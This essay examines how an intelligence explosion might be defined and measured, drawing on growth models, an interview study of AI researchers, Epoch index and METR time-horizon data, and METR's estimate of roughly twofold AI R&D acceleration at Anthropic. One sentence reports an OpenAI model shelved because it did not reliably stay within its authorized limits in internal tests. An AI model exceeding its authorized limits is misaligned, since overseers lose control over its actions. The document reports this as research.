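Two hypothetical systems show how odd the results can be. Both start with a capability of 1. The first adds 1 each round, and its rounds take 1 year, ½ year, ¼ year and so on. The second multiplies its capability A by 2^A each round, and its rounds take 1 year, ½ year, ⅓ year, ¼ year and so on.

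| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Capability after four rounds | 5 | A number with 620 digits |
| Time for four rounds | 1.9 years | 2.1 years |
| Time for infinitely many rounds | 2 years | Infinite |
| Vertical asymptote? | Yes | No |

The first system becomes infinite after two years, though it looks unimpressive until just before then. The second never does, because the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … grows without limit, so the system completes only finitely many rounds by any date. Yet anyone would still call its growth explosive. An asymptote is therefore a poor test of whether AI progress will be too fast to handle, and Ord says that growth without one could still be dangerous.

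He thinks a real asymptote is unlikely because rounds can't become arbitrarily short. Improving a model's tools might take seconds, but training a new model takes much longer, and developing new chipmaking equipment can take decades. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, every doubling from the third onward takes less than three months, but they report that the largest training runs can take three months or more. The doublings could still happen that quickly if each new model brought several at once, or if, as Eth and Davidson expected, developers found ways around long training runs. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how far such methods could go.

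Ord finds it plausible that, if generation time has a minimum, an explosion would go through phases. Progress would begin as exponential growth driven by people. As AI took over more of the work and shortened each generation, growth would become faster than exponential. Once generations couldn't get any shorter, growth would become exponential again, but at a much higher rate. Growth would finally slow as AI approached some limit on its ability.

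We could not tell from measurements during the second phase whether an asymptote lay ahead, because that depends on everything that happens later. If capability grew 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third, the growth rate would be rising, but capability would never become infinite if that pattern continued. Tadepalli's definition has the same problem, because it concerns what eventually happens to the growth rate. Chan and colleagues' definition is vaguer, but people could check it after a few months of very rapid progress.

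### More workers or smarter ones

Several of these models describe growth in something other than intelligence. In Eth and Davidson's example, better software lets the same computers run more copies of an AI, but no copy is more intelligent than the first. Ord calls this a labor explosion, and Solomonoff's growing community of machines was an early example.

He regards these models as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent, and presumably would if that brought faster progress. Chan and colleagues allow for more capable systems in a second version of their calculation, but they have to assume that a given gain in training efficiency is equivalent to a proportional increase in the number of researchers, which they call potentially questionable. An explosion in the amount of AI labor might therefore begin with an AGI that matches human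 experts and produce millions more just like it, without soon producing a superintelligence.

The choice of measure can also change whether growth counts as faster than exponential. If dA/dt = A log A, A grows faster than exponentially, but its logarithm grows only exponentially. If the logarithm is used as the measure of intelligence, the growth rate is constant and there is no explosion by the growth-rate test. An asymptote is harder to remove by changing the measure, because if A becomes infinite at some date, so does its logarithm.

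It can still disappear if the other measure has a maximum. Suppose an AI gets one in every 10 tasks wrong, and its error rate falls by one percentage point a month. After five months it makes one mistake in 20 tasks, after nine months one in 100, and after ten months none at all. The average number of tasks per mistake has become infinite, but accuracy has only risen from 90 to 100 percent. Ord points out that METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like this. A model could complete tasks of any length, within the kinds METR tests, and still be poor at learning from experience or having original ideas.

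### What AI researchers mean by the term

People who build and study AI use the term more loosely. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at the leading AI companies, four had left them, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

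The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion for participants as a process in which AI develops better AI, which does the same again "faster and better than the last time", and capabilities grow exponentially. Past a certain point, the process sustains itself without people. This definition combines several of the ideas above. Exponential growth at a constant rate would not be enough for Cunningham and colleagues or for Tadepalli, because it isn't an acceleration. The phrase "faster and better" does suggest that growth should accelerate, though. The definition is also stricter than Tadepalli's in requiring that people become unnecessary, since his explosion can happen while people still do some of the research.

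Participants used "intelligence explosion", "takeoff", "singularity" and "recursive improvement" in much the same way. All but two were comfortable discussing or speculating about an explosion as the natural consequence of automating AI research, though they disagreed about when it would happen and how fast it would be. But they weren't necessarily predicting one. In 16 of the interviews, participants expressed doubts about explosive growth because of technical constraints, most often computing power.

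They also disagreed about how it would start. Seventeen described a gradual progression in which AI first helps with programming, then works more independently, and eventually makes discoveries. One scientist at a leading company objected to the idea that self-improvement isn't happening today and will start when somebody tries it and gets it to work. Another expected a threshold, saying that AI must be able to evaluate its own answers before it can sustain its own improvement. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles.

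We can't infer from these numbers what AI researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, most of whom did not take part, and chose them for their relevant work and varied opinions rather than at random. One author identified the themes alone, and an AI system classified the participants' positions for the charts. The interviews took place about a year before the most capable models of September 2026 appeared.

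One forecaster in the study, asked about limits that should trigger a government response, said that the more concrete a limit is, the less closely it matches the explosion people worry about. For example, a benchmark score is easy to check, but an AI could reach it without speeding up research.

Outsiders might not see the relevant models. Of the 20 participants with a clear opinion, half expected companies to keep AI for internal use if it could meaningfully speed up AI research, and only a fifth expected them to release it.

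## 2024–2026: how far each leading system was ahead of its predecessor

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the best public record of how far each leading AI model was ahead of the one before it. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks in the index because a single one usually becomes too easy within one to three years. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with ability, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. Epoch estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, so it can compare models that never took the same tests.

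The table shows the models that set records in an early edition of the index, which covered 147 models. The steps come from unrounded scores.

| Record holder | Released | Score | Step in points | Days since the last record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.7 | | |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.7 | 1.1 | 352 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.6 | 0.9 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.4 | 0.7 | 34 |
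| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 1.6 | 38 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.8 | 6.8 | 84 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 140.8 | 4.0 | 96 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 144.3 | 3.4 | 120 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 146.2 | 2.0 | 50 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 3.8 | 63 |

Most of the steps are between one and four points. Adding more models could only make the steps smaller, because each new record holder would split one in two. For example, Epoch AI found in a later edition that o1 led for just over three months, so another model must have passed it before o3 came out.

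The leading model has changed 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, and the median leader kept its lead for about seven weeks. The best score has risen by roughly 15 points a year since April 2024, or about two points every seven weeks, so a typical leader is about two points better than the model it replaces.

### The largest step

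The one step that stands out came in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, its first models that reason at length before answering. In a later edition, Epoch AI gives o1-preview 135.9 points, which is 5.9 more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Before April 2024, Epoch AI estimates, the best score had been rising by about 8 points a year. At that rate, the step was worth

5.9 / 8 ≈ 0.74 years, or about nine months

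The 84 days between the two releases would have brought almost three months of progress anyway, so by AI Impacts' method, o1-preview was about six months ahead of the trend. A ten-year jump, the smallest that AI Impacts counted, would have required more than 80 points, twice the rise from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model of September 2026.

The answer depends on which earlier trend we use:

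| Earlier rate | Progress in the step | Lead over the trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 points a year (from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo) | 39 months | 36 months |
| 8 points a year (before April 2024) | 9 months | 6 months |
| 15 points a year (since April 2024) | 5 months | 2 months |

The first row covers only the thirteen months in which the best score hardly moved. The last row uses a rate that nobody could have known in September 2024. All three leads are far below ten years, but ten years is a very demanding standard for an index that begins in December 2021. A company whose model was three years ahead of everyone else's would have an enormous advantage.

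The size of the lead also depends on the edition. In the early one, o1-preview scores 134.7 and o1-mini 136.8, which would put the lead over the 8-point trend at four to seven and a half months. The step up to GPT-4 may have been larger, since no rival beat it for almost a year, but Epoch warns that scores from before 2023 are highly uncertain.

Recent scores are uncertain as well. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 154.0, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. That interval is as wide as the largest step in the first table. The index is precise enough to rule out a jump of 80 points, but often not precise enough to show which of two successive leaders was better.

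On a single test, the jump in 2024 could look much bigger. On the OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 7 percent, o1-preview 31 percent and o1, three months later, 73 percent. But on FrontierMath, which is much harder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini both scored about 1 percent.

Which system counts as the predecessor can even depend on the subject. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra an overall score of 166, two points above Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167. If programming matters most for AI research, Astra was not an advance over Fable 5.1.

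The best score has since risen to 174, according to Globaia, a website that republishes Epoch's data. If that figure is on the same scale as Astra's 166, the increase since early September is eight points, or more than six months of progress at 15 points a year. But Globaia also lists GPT-4 at only 122, almost four points lower than in the table, so part of the increase may come from a change of scale. More than one model may also have contributed to the increase.

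### A test that started near zero

ARC-AGI-3 gives a very different impression. It tests how efficiently an AI learns to act in interactive environments it has never seen (*Claude Debuts Another Opus*). People can solve all the environments. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, found that the best model scored 0.50 percent when the test came out in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September.

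Meanwhile, the ECI stayed close to its trend. The best score rose 12 points from Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 to Astra in September 2026, or about 15 points a year. The two results are compatible because the index combines more than fifty benchmarks, so a large gain on one barely moves it. A steady index is good evidence that AI did not suddenly improve at everything, but an ability that matters a great deal for research could still have appeared suddenly. ARC-AGI-3 could reveal such an ability if that ability depends on learning in unfamiliar situations.

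We can't convert the ARC-AGI-3 gain into years, because nobody used the test before March 2026 and there is no earlier trend to compare it with. Whether progress sped up also depends on the scale. In percentage points it seems to have sped up sharply, with a gain of about 30 points in the first four months and then almost 33 in six weeks. But Epoch's formula for the ECI counts a rise from 0.5 to 1 percent as about as large as one from 50 to 67 percent, since both roughly double the odds of success. The odds implied by the ARC-AGI-3 scores doubled about every three weeks in both periods. This comparison is rough, because the test rewards efficiency as well as success, but it suggests very fast, steady progress from a very low level.

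The software around a model can matter as much as the model. ARC Prize measured Astra's 62.7 percent with a standard harness, the program that passes information between the model and the test. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 percent with a harness that used OpenAI's own methods for managing what the model remembers. That 37.2-point difference is larger than the 32.5-point difference between Opus 5 and Astra on the standard harness. Comparing Opus 5's 30.2 percent with Astra's 99.9 percent would make the improvement between the models look more than twice as large.

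### Time horizons beyond the test

METR's time horizons seem better suited to the question, because they measure how much work a model can do by itself. METR estimated the 50 percent time horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, about three and a half hours for GPT-5, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. A month later, METR evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and could only put its time horizon at 16 hours or more, because it considers its current tasks unreliable above that level.

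If Mythos Preview's true time horizon was 16 hours, it was less than two months of progress ahead of Opus 4.6, assuming time horizons double every 131 days. If it was 48 hours, the gap was almost nine months. METR's result fits both. To measure the gap between systems this capable, METR would need many more tasks that take people several days or weeks, and would have to pay people to complete them for comparison.

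### Predecessors that outsiders could not use

These comparisons mostly leave out models that companies have trained but not released. METR examined Anthropic's internal data on three recent unreleased models and interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff from August to October 2026 for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October.

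On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model with different safeguards (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*). In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, on his blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz identifies the model as a variant of Model 3 and notes that METR had tested an early version of Model 3 that was better at AI research than the released one.

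For customers, the predecessor of Fable 5.2 was Fable 5.1 or Claude Opus 5.5, both released in September. Anthropic's researchers had Model 2 immediately before it, and they already had Model 4 by the time customers got Fable 5.2.

There were similar gaps at OpenAI. It released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and was soon briefing officials in Washington about the more powerful Astra, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. Customers got Astra in September. Later that month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in internal tests. Epoch later tested GPT-6.2 Astra. An outsider would naturally compare it with GPT-6 Astra, the last version to reach the public.

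Unreleased models can also hide an acceleration. In another post on thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz writes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress stepped up once, at Mythos, and that its rate did not otherwise change. He thinks this argument fails once the internal models are included. Estimates of the acceleration rose less dramatically than this suggests. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic estimated 1.7 times when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR got 1.9 times with the newer models.

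### Twice as fast inside Anthropic

METR estimated that progress on Anthropic's own version of the ECI has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it was before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). After considering other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

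METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If that estimate is right, Anthropic would still be progressing about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help as it was before the acceleration.

These conclusions are hard to check. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR admits that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgment far more than is ideal, and that much of the removed evidence has several plausible interpretations.

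The published estimate also varies with the analysis, from 1.1 to 2.9 under different treatments of the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). One possible reason for the drop is that Anthropic's early progress was unusually slow, which METR lists among the ways it might have overestimated the acceleration. For example, if one company gains 10 points in the first year and 20 in the second as it catches up, its rate of progress doubles even if the industry's best score rises by a steady 15 points a year.

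METR also warns that Anthropic's index concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check. On the other hand, some growth rates had recently risen again, and the index had sometimes underestimated gains in real-world impact. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident about this either, because it had changed its mind several times during the assessment.

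Even so, a clear acceleration would be a surprise. Most of METR's team had not expected one, and Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

Anthropic found that there had been no sustained twofold acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also thought that the public version of the August risk report understated the acceleration.

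When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 four days later, it again decided that the model did not cross its threshold for accelerating AI research. Mowshowitz argues that nobody could say this with confidence after METR's report. Part of the disagreement is again about the predecessor, because METR's estimate extends to Model 4, while Mythos 5.2 is based on Model 3. But Mowshowitz considers the two models reasonably close in ability, so this difference can't explain much of the disagreement.

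Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him promising that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

A twofold acceleration, or two years of progress in one, is far below what Chan and colleagues call an intelligence explosion. But if METR is right that AI caused most of the acceleration, AI began speeding up AI research substantially before anyone had fully automated it. In May, METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking this possibility.

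### What AI does in the laboratory

Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the code Anthropic approved rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. Code is only part of research, and Anthropic has since published a broader measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. That share rose from under 1 percent in early 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind this measure, so it may be systematically too high or too low.

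If Claude did 26 percent of the work and people concentrated on the rest, the smallest gain in Davidson's simple formula would be

1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times

A twofold gain would require Claude to do half the work. But Claude also helps with work that people lead. Anthropic's staff told METR that such help was still the main way AI sped up their research, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon contribute more.

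Staff who used the best internal model said it made them 12 times as productive on average, twice the figure they had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. This could be consistent with progress that is only twice as fast. If AI made people 12 times as fast at 55 percent of the work and did nothing for the other 45 percent, the work as a whole would go only about twice as fast. The answers came from informal polls on Slack, and METR considers them very weak evidence.

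OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurement, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". By this it meant a system that, with people directing the work, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. According to Chan and colleagues, GPT-6 also failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

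An intern of this kind could be very useful and still be unable to run a research project. Chan and colleagues mention one automated system that came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers, so the agents could not have learned the answers from published work. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

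Two papers are a very small sample, and people may be unusually critical of answers to questions they have worked on themselves. Both models have since been overtaken. But the result fits the laboratories' own accounts, in which people still choose the questions and judge the answers.

The most direct test of the feedback is still Cunningham and colleagues' threshold of 15 percent more research productivity per ECI point. A new leading system typically scores two points above the last, so it would have to raise productivity by about a third to meet the threshold. Chan and colleagues agree that AI has not reached this level, but think newer systems are probably approaching it.

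METR's later report doesn't settle the matter, because it estimates how fast Anthropic's models improve, not how productive its researchers are. The staff polls do address productivity. At 15 percent per point, productivity doubles in about five points. If Mythos 5 and the newest internal model were less than five points apart, the staff's answers, taken literally, would put Anthropic past the threshold. These answers are opinions and shouldn't be taken that literally, but a careful comparison using measured output would be one of the most useful things a laboratory could publish.

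### Has the first AGI already arrived?

Some people think the first AGI has arrived, or very nearly. OpenAI announced that Astra had saturated ARC-AGI-3, meaning its score left almost no room for improvement. ARC Prize replied that it was not claiming Astra was an AGI, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed that it was one.

Much of this disagreement is about how capable an AI must be to count as an AGI. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* uses a fairly modest standard, an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks they can do with a computer. Ethan Mollick, who wrote it, gave Fable 5.2 several very different jobs. It turned a small keyboard into a game console on the first attempt. Asked to start a business, it considered 22 ideas, then read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce the first issues of a newsletter for equipment sellers. Mollick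 concluded that Fable 5.2 was "almost" an AGI, because it was still well below human ability in important parts of many tasks.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's staff. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on the ECI, Epoch's index of more than fifty benchmarks. A model can therefore have the highest ECI score and still be unable to replace Epoch's staff.

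If the bar for AGI is low enough that Astra was the first, then the first AGI did not arrive in a jump. Its closest rival at the time was two points behind on the ECI, or about seven weeks of progress at the recent rate. There was also no intelligence explosion, by Chan and colleagues' definition, in the following two months. This doesn't rule out a later one, since their calculation takes 17 months to reach a tenfold pace, even starting from full automation. But it is evidence against the prediction that the first AGI would explode within days.

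It also bears on the board-game test that the commenter who expected a sudden explosion proposed in the 2023 debate about "the very first AGI". ARC-AGI-3 is similar and arguably harder, because the AI has to work out for itself what to do. The commenter could reasonably answer that 62.7 percent is still below human level and that the 99.9 percent depended on OpenAI's help with memory, but neither answer leaves much room for a sudden jump. If the missing ability is now largely present, it arrived over about six months across several models, and the leading systems before Astra already had part of it.

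If Astra and Fable 5.2 are not AGIs, either could be the first AGI's predecessor, or at least an ancestor of it. In that case, the predecessor already leads a substantial share of the research in at least one laboratory and probably makes that laboratory's progress noticeably faster. An AGI built from such a system would arrive when research was already accelerating. Anyone who still expects a jump has to explain which missing ability would make the AGI so much better at research than a system that already does a quarter of it.

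The missing ability may be the judgment to choose good questions and recognize bad results, which would fit the failures Kirgis and colleagues found. If so, a modest improvement in judgment could enormously increase the amount of research AI could finish alone, even if the ECI rose by only two or three points. Anyone looking for a jump would therefore learn more from repeating Kirgis and colleagues' test on each new internal model than from waiting for the next ECI record.

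If AGI instead means an AI that can do nearly all AI research, it has not arrived. Axios notes that people still choose research goals, check results and oversee the computers that train new models. But industry leaders talk as if the explosion has begun. Sam Altman said in the summer of 2026 that "We are now, like, in the singularity," and Elon Musk said much the same. Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, preferred the phrase "foothills of the singularity". Axios defines the singularity as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own development. By that definition, Altman's claim is defensible if METR's estimate is roughly right.
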